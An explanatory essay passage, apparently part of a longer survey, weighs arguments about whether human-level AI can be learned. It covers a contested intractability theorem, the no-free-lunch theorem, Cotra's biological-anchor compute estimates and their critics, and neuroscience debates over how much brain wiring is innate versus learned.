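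The central objection in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) is that the proof shows only that some functions are easy to sample from but impossible for systems like language models to learn. This is a much weaker claim than that human behaviour is one of those functions. Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, set out the objection at length in a 2026 reply in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

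If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also imply that learning to sort the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, yet networks such as EfficientNet-B2 sort them into a thousand categories well. It would even imply that learning to sort pictures by brightness is intractable.

In the brightness case, the pictures are 100 by 100 pixels, and each pixel has a grey value from 0 to 255. A picture is "bright" if its average value is above a cut-off that the learner doesn't know. This becomes an AI-by-Learning problem if the pictures are the situations, the labels "bright" and "not bright" are the behaviours, and the goal is to find a short program that beats chance. If D can be any distribution of pictures and labels, the four steps above still apply as the pictures get larger, and they lead to the conclusion that the task is intractable.

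But there is an easy method, which is to average the pixels in each labelled picture and put the cut-off halfway between the brightest "dark" picture and the darkest "bright" one. If the averages are spread evenly over their range, this method misclassifies about one new picture in 200 after learning from 100 labelled pictures, and about one in 2,000 after learning from 1,000. The amount of arithmetic grows only in proportion to the size of the pictures.

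A second task uses the same pictures but different labels. Each label is the first bit of the picture's encryption under a secret 128-bit key. A short program that contains the key predicts every label. A few hundred labelled pictures hold enough information to identify the key, since each one rules out about half of the wrong keys. But if the cipher is secure, nobody without the key can predict labels better than chance in any feasible amount of time. Both tasks fit the definition of AI-by-Learning, and tasks like the second are enough to make the general problem intractable.

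The brightness method works because its designer assumed that only the average brightness matters, not the arrangement of the pixels. Such an assumption is an inductive bias, a built-in preference that makes some patterns easier for a learner to find than others. The same bias would be useless for the encrypted labels. Whether learning is feasible depends on how well the learner's bias fits the distribution.

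That makes the proof hard to repair. For any single distribution, a method with the right program already built in succeeds immediately. A theorem about all methods therefore has to cover a family of distributions, and someone would have to define precisely which ones are human-like. A theorem about one kind of learner, such as a language model trained by gradient descent, would have to describe that learner's bias. A proof that some part of human behaviour is hard to learn would have to define that part.

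The theorem only requires a program to beat chance, which causes another problem when one applies it to real people. Suppose that the behaviours are typed replies. Nearly all long strings of zeros and ones are gibberish, so random guessing almost never produces something a person might say. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything does so quite often, which easily beats chance. This trivial program therefore meets van Rooij and colleagues' standard in ordinary conversation, even though they claim that existing AIs fail to meet it. Its success is no sign of intelligence, but it does suggest that the difficulty in the theorem comes from strange distributions rather than from human conversation.

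Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy would rather doubt P ≠ NP than accept the unlikely event. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that no physical process could tractably produce human-level intelligence. It applies less directly to the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not have to imitate samples of existing human behaviour. It also doesn't show that producing such intelligence is practical, since a process that is tractable in the technical sense can still take far more computation than engineers have.

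None of this proves that a machine can learn human-like behaviour with a feasible amount of data and computation. Some of what people do may be much harder to learn than brightness. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a human-level language system, it will be before anyone has formally proved that it is possible. He also finds that many sceptical arguments about language models are about what the models can learn, even when they seem to be about what such models could ever do. One example is the argument that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could probably represent one, so the question is whether it would learn one from text.

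Van Rooij's group has continued to rely on the theorem. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, by van Rooij and Guest, restates it without discussing the objection and predicts that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. Van Rooij and Guest accept in a footnote that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", so they disagree with the optimists about whether such performance can extend to every kind of situation. Without a valid proof, the evidence on that question has to come from experiments and the record of actual systems.

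### The no-free-lunch theorem

People also cite an older result against general-purpose learning, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. According to the theorem, all methods of learning from labelled examples do equally well on inputs outside their training set when performance is averaged, with equal weight, over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

A lamp controlled by three switches shows why. The switches have eight possible settings, and someone has tried six of them. For the other two, the lamp could be on for both, off for both, or on for just one, which can happen in two ways. Any prediction gets both settings right in one of these four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last, so it averages one out of two, the same as tossing a coin. This is true even if the lamp has so far been on exactly when the first switch was up, because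 among all possible lamps, that pattern fails on any untried setting as often as it holds.

But the possible lamps are not equally common in the real world, where most have sensible wiring. One algorithm can be better than another for a particular problem, even though none is best for every problem. In the lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, Grigoryan (2026) warns that the theorem is commonly misread as ruling this out. The brightness method is far better than a coin toss at sorting pictures by brightness, though it would do badly on most other ways of labelling them.

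The theorem does imply that examples alone are never enough. A learner has to favour some patterns over others before it sees any data, and its preferences have to suit the world it is in. This is a problem for reading (b) if "a simple learning rule" means a rule with no assumptions. But the theorem does not establish how much of this bias a learner needs. A general preference for simple rules might be enough, which is far less than the elaborate inborn design that worried Bostrom.

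To be useful, a bias must suit the problem and also lead the learner to good settings in a feasible amount of computation. With the encrypted pictures, a learner that favoured short programs would be right to look for one containing a key, but it could never search through all the possible keys.

Evolution supplied the bias in animals, and designers supply some of it in artificial networks when they choose the wiring, such as convolution, and the training method. Data can supply more, because a network trained on a lot of text carries biases from that text into its next task. But data cannot be the only source, because the network needed some bias to learn anything general from the text in the first place.

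## Estimates of the computing evolution used

If engineers have to repeat evolution's search for a brain that learns well, it matters how much computation that search took. The best-known estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the forecast Kokotajlo was arguing with. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. Her rough guides were several amounts of computation from biology, which she called anchors.

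### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems performed between the first animals with neurons and modern humans. Cotra multiplied three numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The first nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and Cotra rounded to powers of ten. The other two numbers describe nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10²⁰ and 10²² are alive at any time. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, which gives roughly 10⁴ FLOP per second, assuming one operation per synapse per second.

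Cotra's estimate is based on worms because there are so many of them that together they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, compared with 7 × 10²⁴ for seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ each. There were also no humans for nearly all of the 600 million years, while Cotra assumed that tiny animals were about as numerous throughout that time as they are now.

GPT-3's training run used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which on this scale is about as much computing as evolution did in a thirtieth of a second. Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other and expected that more research could easily improve it. The number of nematodes alone is uncertain by a factor of 100.

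### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra assumed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, from birth to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

Cotra multiplied the raw figure by 1,000 to get her forecast, partly because existing systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a network would have to learn. Cotra admitted that the factor was "somewhat arbitrary".

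That gave 10²⁷ FLOP. She then ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and assigned less probability to the range up to 10²⁷, because some company would probably have paid for a training run that size already if it could produce transformative AI. This raised the median to 10²⁸. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the forecast gives 10²⁷ as the estimate implied by the brain's speed, but that number already includes the factor of 1,000.

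### The anchors in between

The genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution searched over genomes, not directly over brains, and that a human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. Cotra estimated that training a model that runs about as fast as a brain but has only 750 million adjustable numbers would take about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, assuming that judging each change requires years of experience. Such a model would have to grow a huge network from a short description, as DNA does, and she doubted that researchers could design one quickly. She also thought that, if this anchor were right, a small model that learned new video games as fast as people do would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had built one.

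Cotra gave most weight to three anchors that assume gradient descent on a network performing about ten times as many operations per second as a brain. They differ in how long the network must act before its trainers can tell whether a change has helped. A second may be enough for predicting the next word, but a year might be needed for learning new skills as well as people do, because natural selection acted on animals over whole generations. Each data point would then require about 30 million times as much computation. Cotra called this length of time her biggest source of uncertainty.

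The table sets her medians beside the largest known training run of 2026, GPT-6 Astra's, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's probability | Orders of magnitude above GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% | 1 |
| Network judged over seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 4 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 6.5 |
| Network judged over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 7.5 |
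| Network judged over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 11 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 14 |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

### Training runs past the lifetime figure

The table omits the raw lifetime figure because training runs exceeded it years ago. Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, whose *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which Our World in Data reported in December 2026, is nearly 1,000 times the raw lifetime figure, but only about as much computation as evolution used in a minute and a half.

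The true record may be higher, since many of the newest leading models have no published estimate. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which would barely change the comparison.

PaLM's training compute exceeded the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, but PaLM did not reach human-level intelligence. Models kept improving as training compute grew by another two and a half orders of magnitude, with no obvious jump at the lifetime figure.

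This tests reading (b), hardware plus a simple learning rule. A machine running gradient descent at brain-scale speed for 32 years would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM was trained with more computation than that and a vast amount of text, but this was not enough to produce human-level intelligence with the methods of 2022. So the version of (b) in which gradient descent learns as efficiently as a child is false, at least for those methods. The test does not rule out a version that allows thousands of times more computation. It has no bearing on reading (a), because PaLM's weights were trained, and little bearing on (c), which concerns the pace of research.

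The test is also imperfect because PaLM had less than a hundredth as many weights as a brain has synapses, and reached its total computation by processing far more text than anyone could read. A brain-sized network with a child's amount of experience would have used the same computation very differently.

### Selection effects

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned whether the evolution anchor, at the other end of the range, is a safe upper bound just because a search of that size produced human intelligence. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, so they would see the same success whether intelligence evolves on most planets with animals or on one in a trillion. If Earth was very lucky, a second search of the same size would probably fail.

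*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of Cotra's estimate. It includes an analysis by the researcher Ege Erdil, who concluded that luck could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷.

Erdil started from a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10²⁰, after about six very unlikely steps. One long search on a single planet is much more useful than many short ones. If six unlikely steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all grows roughly with the sixth power of the time available, as long as that chance is small. Searching ten times as long therefore makes success about a million times as likely. Making up for odds of one in 10²⁰ would take a search only about 2,000 times as long, so the anchor would not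 have to rise by a factor of 10²⁰.

Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model, the unlikely steps are evenly spaced on average, which puts the last one about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed in the last ten million years, as Erdil suggested, their development involved none of the unlikely steps.

That second argument is weak, since we can infer little about a single planet from an average spacing. It also conflicts with Cotra's view that selection improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. But some of the luck may have come before neurons existed, for example in the origin of life, and engineers who start with working neurons don't need to repeat that part.

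### Environments, energy and waste

Cotra counted only the computation done by nervous systems. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating an environment for the animals, and the computation needed for that depends almost entirely on how detailed the environment has to be.

Ahuja and Schmidt describe two extreme estimates. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suggested the video game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere as possible guides. Running the hardware for either for a billion years would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹. A blogger called Meandering Moose instead proposed simulating every atom and arrived at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think even that is probably too low for such a simulation, because it allows only one FLOP per atom per second.

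The low figures are also too low for a real rerun of evolution, because they cover only one world with little in it. Cotra's estimate involves 10²¹ animals. If simulating each animal's body and surroundings took 100 times as much computation as simulating its nervous system, the total would be about 10⁴³. Jennifer Lin, another critic, pointed out that a rerun would also need a space of possible brains to search, and that nobody knows how to specify the one evolution used. Real brains have complicated feedback connections and change their structure during life.

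Erdil tried to avoid these problems by starting from the Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and the physical limit on how much computation a joule can support. After large deductions for inefficiency and for energy that had nothing to do with evolution, he estimated 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human body, which they assumed gets more computation from a joule than the average process on Earth. This gave them an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. The bound is less certain than it sounds. A person uses about 100 joules a second, so a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gets 10¹³ FLOP from each joule the body uses. At that rate, Erdil's full energy budget would give about 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10⁴⁰ requires assuming that only about one joule in two million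 counts. Ahuja and Schmidt say that converting energy into FLOP this way "might be fundamentally flawed". Their figure is best treated as a second rough estimate, which happens to be within a factor of ten of Cotra's.

All of these estimates concern natural evolution, which was an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Cotra noted that the number of animals depended on how many the environment could feed, not on how many a search for intelligence needed. Survival was also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can easily die of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom added that much of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A designer could select for intelligence directly and avoid those mutations.

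None of them could say how much computation this would save. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. Cotra also expected savings, but left her median at 10⁴¹ to make up for computation she had omitted, such as simulating the DNA of very simple animals.

Existing networks give some idea of how large the savings can be. Recognising objects is useful to almost any animal with eyes, so selection acted on it for a very long time. ResNet-152 learned to classify photographs with about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which by Cotra's estimate is what evolution used in a millionth of a second. The search argument's premise that no practical method beats evolution by much looks badly wrong for this ability.

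However, ResNet-152 learned from pictures that people had labelled, so it got part of its ability from brains that evolution had already produced. Its performance shows that engineers who can use human-made data don't need as much computing as evolution used to produce a particular skill, but it leaves open how much computing human-level intelligence would require without such data.

### Yudkowsky's objection

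Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks refining these numbers is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he argues that how much computation one method uses is a poor guide to how much a different method will need. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when computers would be able to draw 20 watts.

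Computation is more relevant to intelligence than electricity is, but the objection still applies when the methods differ. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords to prepared replies, would not have turned into GPT-3 on a bigger computer. Yudkowsky therefore expected progress to come from new methods that nobody could foresee, and recommended discarding the biological anchors.

The comparisons above support him on the main point. Gradient descent needed far less computation than evolution to recognise objects, and PaLM used more than a human lifetime's worth of computation without reaching human level. A FLOP of gradient descent is not equivalent to a FLOP of evolution or childhood, so it is hard to use any of the anchors as a precise threshold. This problem applies equally to optimists who rely on the lifetime anchor and sceptics who rely on the evolution anchor.

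According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thought the right anchor for the computing needed to train AI lay somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. He expected new methods to move AI away from blind trial and error and towards the way a child learns as much as possible from each experience. Evolution and childhood are 17 orders of magnitude apart on this measure, so the range is too wide to give a date.

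Shulman replied that better algorithms have mostly followed soon after better hardware, which is reading (c) again. If he is right, we can predict progress from available computation even though different methods use it differently. Lin disagreed and thought the necessary breakthroughs might take much more than 30 years.

### How the forecast turned out

Cotra combined her anchors with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2026 Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that she had been close on spending and the price of computation. But she had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was nearer 200%.

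Cotra had said that she had researched this part least. Her main source was one paper on image recognition, and she assumed slower progress than it reported because she expected a transformative task to be harder to improve. Alexander's explanation is that image recognition was an easy task by then and most of the simple improvements had already been made, while there was much more room to improve at the frontier.

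The error matters because it compounds. Alexander compares growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently it is used. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of 3.6 times a year, while the later data showed 10.7 times. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the first rate and less than 12 years at the second.

When the analyst John Crox put the newer data into a later version of the model, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations. The match is mild support at best, because it only compares one forecast with others and can't show which anchor is right. Alexander also found that the choice of anchors made little difference, because keeping only the brain-sized network judged over hours or days barely changed the result.

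He is less critical of the method than Yudkowsky was. He argues that by 2026 no new paradigm had made the old measurements useless, and that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. The main exception was models that appeared around 2024 and use extra computation while answering, but he considers this too small a change to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050.

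Alexander also says that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute", which fits poorly with his own numbers. His figure of 10.7-fold yearly growth combines a factor of 3.6 from more computation with a factor of 3 from methods that use it better. Better methods therefore supplied almost half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. This counts against the view that hardware produced nearly all the improvement, though Shulman could answer that researchers needed the hardware to find the methods.

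The 200% figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

If the figure is roughly right, it also changes the comparison with the anchors, because Cotra stated them all for 2020 methods. A threefold improvement each year for six years multiplies to about 700, so GPT-6 Astra's training run would equal about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is well above the adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸, a little over one order of magnitude below the brain-sized network that takes the least compute to train, and 11 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

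## What genomes and animal brains show about built-in wiring

An animal inherits a genome and builds its brain from that genome and from experience. If genomes hold most of a brain's useful settings, engineers who start from random weights lack something that took evolution, by Cotra's estimate, about 10⁴¹ FLOP to find. Engineers may have much less to find if genomes hold little more than a good learning method.

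### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome is a string of about 3 × 10⁹ chemical letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording the strength of each to 5 bits, or 32 levels, would take 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is already about 80,000 times as much as the genome holds. A full description must also list which neurons the synapses join. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list of targets needs

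10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. This calculation comes from Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, who calls the mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, which shortens the list, but picking one of 10,000 neighbours still takes 13 bits, and the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long. Much of the genome also concerns other organs.

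Tiny brains have no such bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 2 × 10⁸ bits, while a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons has only about 90,000 entries. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, which gives some support to Kokotajlo's guess that a worm's genes may contain instructions for each neuron individually.

Some AI researchers argue that the human genome, at a gigabyte, is too small to encode a brain, so nearly everything must come from learning. Zador concludes from the same numbers that the genome holds compressed wiring rules, which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. The calculation is consistent with both views because it rules out only a genome that lists the connections one by one.

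Short rules can differ greatly in how much computation they take to follow, as Zador's examples show. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size with very little computation. "Find the network that plays Go as well as possible" is just as short, but following it takes an enormous search. A genome could contain both rules that give an animal a skill at birth, like the first, and rules that make it learn, like the second.

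The genome's size is also a poor measure of how hard it was to find. The secret key in the encrypted-picture example fits into 16 bytes, yet no learner could feasibly find it. So even if 750 megabytes is a small amount of information, it doesn't follow that engineers will soon come up with something equivalent.

### Zador's case for innate wiring

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, begins by noting that most animals have little time to learn. Squirrels only a few months old leap between trees, colts walk a few hours after birth, and spiders can hunt without practice. By contrast, one artificial network trained on more than ten million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers.

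Many researchers inferred that animals must have a much better learning method that doesn't need labels. Zador thinks even an excellent method could not explain the colt's abilities, because it has had almost no experience to learn from. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth.

Zador's best evidence comes from the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still grow up to dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from the mother who raised them. Zador also notes that rats that have never met a fox avoid the smell of fox urine, and that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them the first time they see one.

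Natural selection tends to favor such abilities. Suppose two species are equally capable as adults, but one starts life at 98% of adult performance and the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning. More of the first species' young will survive that month. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes too quickly for genes to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

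Like Hannun, Zador therefore sees two searches, one by evolution and one by each animal as it learns. An engineer who trains a network from random weights carries out both searches at once, so a child's learning is the wrong comparison for that training. This would help explain why PaLM fell short of human-level intelligence even though its training took more computation than a human lifetime does.

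Zador also made a stronger claim, that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. In 2019 he wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and that scaling up existing methods did not seem likely to change this. Language models have since far surpassed four-year-olds at both, starting from random weights. They needed vastly more text than a child hears, as one would expect if they lack an inherited head start, but their success still counts against Zador's claim.

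Most of Zador's examples also come from animals that learn much less than we do. He accepts that humans are an outlier, and in an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory he estimates that we spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals, though he thinks we are born with circuits that are ready for language.

### Hiesinger's case that growth has no shortcut

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, studies how genes wire the brains of flies. He agrees that inherited information is essential, but thinks AI researchers overlook the work of unpacking it. He argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* that this information has to unfold step by step, using time and energy, with "no shortcuts".

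Growth works by feedback, with each stage depending on the one before. The genes active in a cell make products that switch other genes on or off. As cells divide, move and send out fibres, they change the signals their neighbours receive and therefore which genes become active next. The only way to find out what wiring a genome produces is to let the organism grow, because no part of the genome describes the finished wiring.

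TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* presents Hiesinger's views alongside a comparison with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Despite these simple rules, some starting patterns can carry out any computation, and no general method can predict what a pattern will eventually do without running it.

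Hiesinger says that a gigabyte of genome can produce far more than a gigabyte of information through growth. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin for the seemingly opposite claim that a program cannot create anything more complex than itself and its data. The disagreement is mostly about what "information" and "complexity" mean. Chaitin measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and by that measure growth adds only what comes in through chance and experience. But a full description of the grown brain can still be far too long to write out, and producing the brain takes a lot of computation. Hiesinger's claim is best read as a claim about this computation, which he thinks nobody can skip.

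If he is right, growth adds to the computation needed to repeat evolution's search. Growing one brain from a known genome might be feasible, but someone searching for a good genome would have to grow a network from every candidate before testing it. Hiesinger and his colleagues tried this on a specific task. He said on Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022) that growing networks and selecting among them took far more time and energy than ordinary training, which itself takes a lot.

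AI may not need growth, because even if there is no shortcut to the particular network that a human genome produces, there may be an easier way to a different network with the same abilities. GPT-3 learned to translate without growing. Hiesinger told TechTalks that nobody had yet shown what an evolved, growing network could do that deep learning could not. He also considers "human-level intelligence" a confused goal, because every species has its own kind of intelligence. A monarch butterfly, for example, weighs about half a gram and navigates across a continent using abilities that he says are entirely genetic. His claim that biology offers the only known path applies to making a humanlike mind, which may be much harder than matching what people can do.

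### The cortex as a general learning system

The opposing view is that most of the human brain is a general learning system, and that evolution made it powerful mainly by enlarging it. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) argues that the only innate parts are the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits. Cannell thinks as brains evolved to be larger, genomes stopped specifying individual connections and began specifying whole modules, which development fills with repeating patterns. The main visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, but describing it may take no more genetic information than a much smaller area would.

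Cannell relies heavily on cases in which one part of the cortex takes over the work of another. In the ferret experiment that persuaded Bostrom, the hearing area came to process visual signals. Similarly, some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in areas that normally handle vision, even though none of their ancestors evolved a circuit for echolocation.

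A critic replied in the comments that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one can cause a lasting and very specific disability such as face blindness, and that many mammals show complex behaviour at birth. Cannell answered that damaging a region destroys whatever it has learned, so face blindness fits both views. He added that animals with small brains and short lives gain less from learning and rely more on older parts of the brain. Rabbits can do much of their movement without a cortex, while large primates depend on theirs almost completely.

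The rewiring results are good evidence that the cortex is flexible, but they don't show that it has no useful starting structure. Cannell concedes that the ferrets' rewired area worked less well than a normal visual area. He thinks the crude surgery could explain this, but the normal area could also have better wiring for vision from the start.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume is useless at birth and becomes useful only through learning (*“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised January 2026). This portion includes the cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth.

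Byrnes does not think that the learning parts are blank. Their innate features include:

- rules for changing connections;
- rules for producing outputs;
- a large-scale wiring plan;
- settings such as how fast each area learns.

What they lack at birth, on his view, is anything like trained weights.

Built-in brainstem circuits could reconcile Zador's examples with a mostly learned brain. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run. Colts could similarly have brainstem circuits for walking, and deer mice for digging. Byrnes complains that Zador discusses the brain as a whole without considering that the cortex and brainstem might be very different.

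Some of Byrnes's evidence comes from the genomic bottleneck. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which seem to mix incoming signals in many combinations. He finds it hard to imagine that less than a gigabyte of genome determines exactly which signal reaches which cell. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in how similar cells are wired. If that wiring is partly random, the neurons that receive these cells' output have to learn what the signals mean.

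Direct evidence from babies is harder to get. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, some learning may happen before birth, and it is difficult to tell which part of the brain controls a newborn's movements. Byrnes says he is confident in the hypothesis mostly because it has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a reasonable way to choose a working hypothesis, but it is a weak test because he judges the explanations himself. He isn't sure how many neuroscientists agree with him.

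Innate information could also matter a great deal without specifying much of the cortex's wiring. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the hardwired parts of the brain set the goals and reward signals that determine what the rest learns. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error, and the song would still be innate in the ordinary sense.

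If Byrnes is right, engineers need to find a learning method rather than the contents of an adult brain, which is a much smaller task. But this supports reading (b), hardware plus a simple learning rule researchers already have, only if gradient descent is good enough. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, also by Byrnes, argues that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep network's, so there is no reason to expect performance to improve with size and data in the same way. He says working out how the brain's learning parts operate might take 5, 20 or 100 years.

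### Compressing a network through a small genome

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) used two artificial networks to test whether a small genome can hold the wiring of a network that works at birth. The small network acts as the genome and produces the weights of the large one, which does a task such as recognising handwritten digits.

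In the digit experiment, each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that help real neurons find their partners. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. It has far too few weights of its own to store every connection individually, so it has to encode patterns in the wiring.

Training repeated three steps:

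1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's output, and start again.

The researchers then tested large networks generated directly from the genome, with no further training. A network with random weights would score about 10% on both tasks below.

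| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the weights in the digit network, its score fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their overall distribution. The method also worked for the video game BeamRider, where a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the network produced nearly perfect play from the start.

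Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would keep the most general features of the wiring and so help with new tasks, but the results were mixed. A genome for digits slightly slowed a network's learning to recognise clothes. A genome for the colour photographs cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but copying all the uncompressed weights worked equally well.

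Compression helped when the researchers transferred only the network's earliest layer, which detects simple visual features. The new network then reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer without compression. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers were too specific to the old task.

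The benefit was clearest in a simulated cheetah. After ordinary training, it often moved in odd ways, such as sliding along on its back. With a genome 4.9 times smaller than the network, it ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by half, it also adapted much faster than a cheetah with an uncompressed network that had to unlearn an odd way of moving.

These experiments confirm that a short description can encode working wiring, as Zador argued. The best result compressed the wiring about 3,500-fold, but the human genome would have to compress a full list of the brain's connections by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because each neuron needs only a unique label. But this is the minimum needed to tell neurons apart, and it doesn't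 show that such a small genome could encode useful wiring for a large brain.

The method also did not reduce the computation needed to find good wiring. For the digits, the researchers repeated the three steps 500 times, using a sixth of the training pictures each time, or about 83 passes through the data. Ordinary training reached 98% in about 20 passes. They also used gradient descent throughout and fed the trained weights back into the genome, which real genes cannot do. On the colour photographs, networks with a genome started at a higher score but then learned no faster than others starting from the same score. An inherited head start can be very valuable to an animal that has to survive its first day, but it is less useful to an engineer who can copy trained weights between machines.

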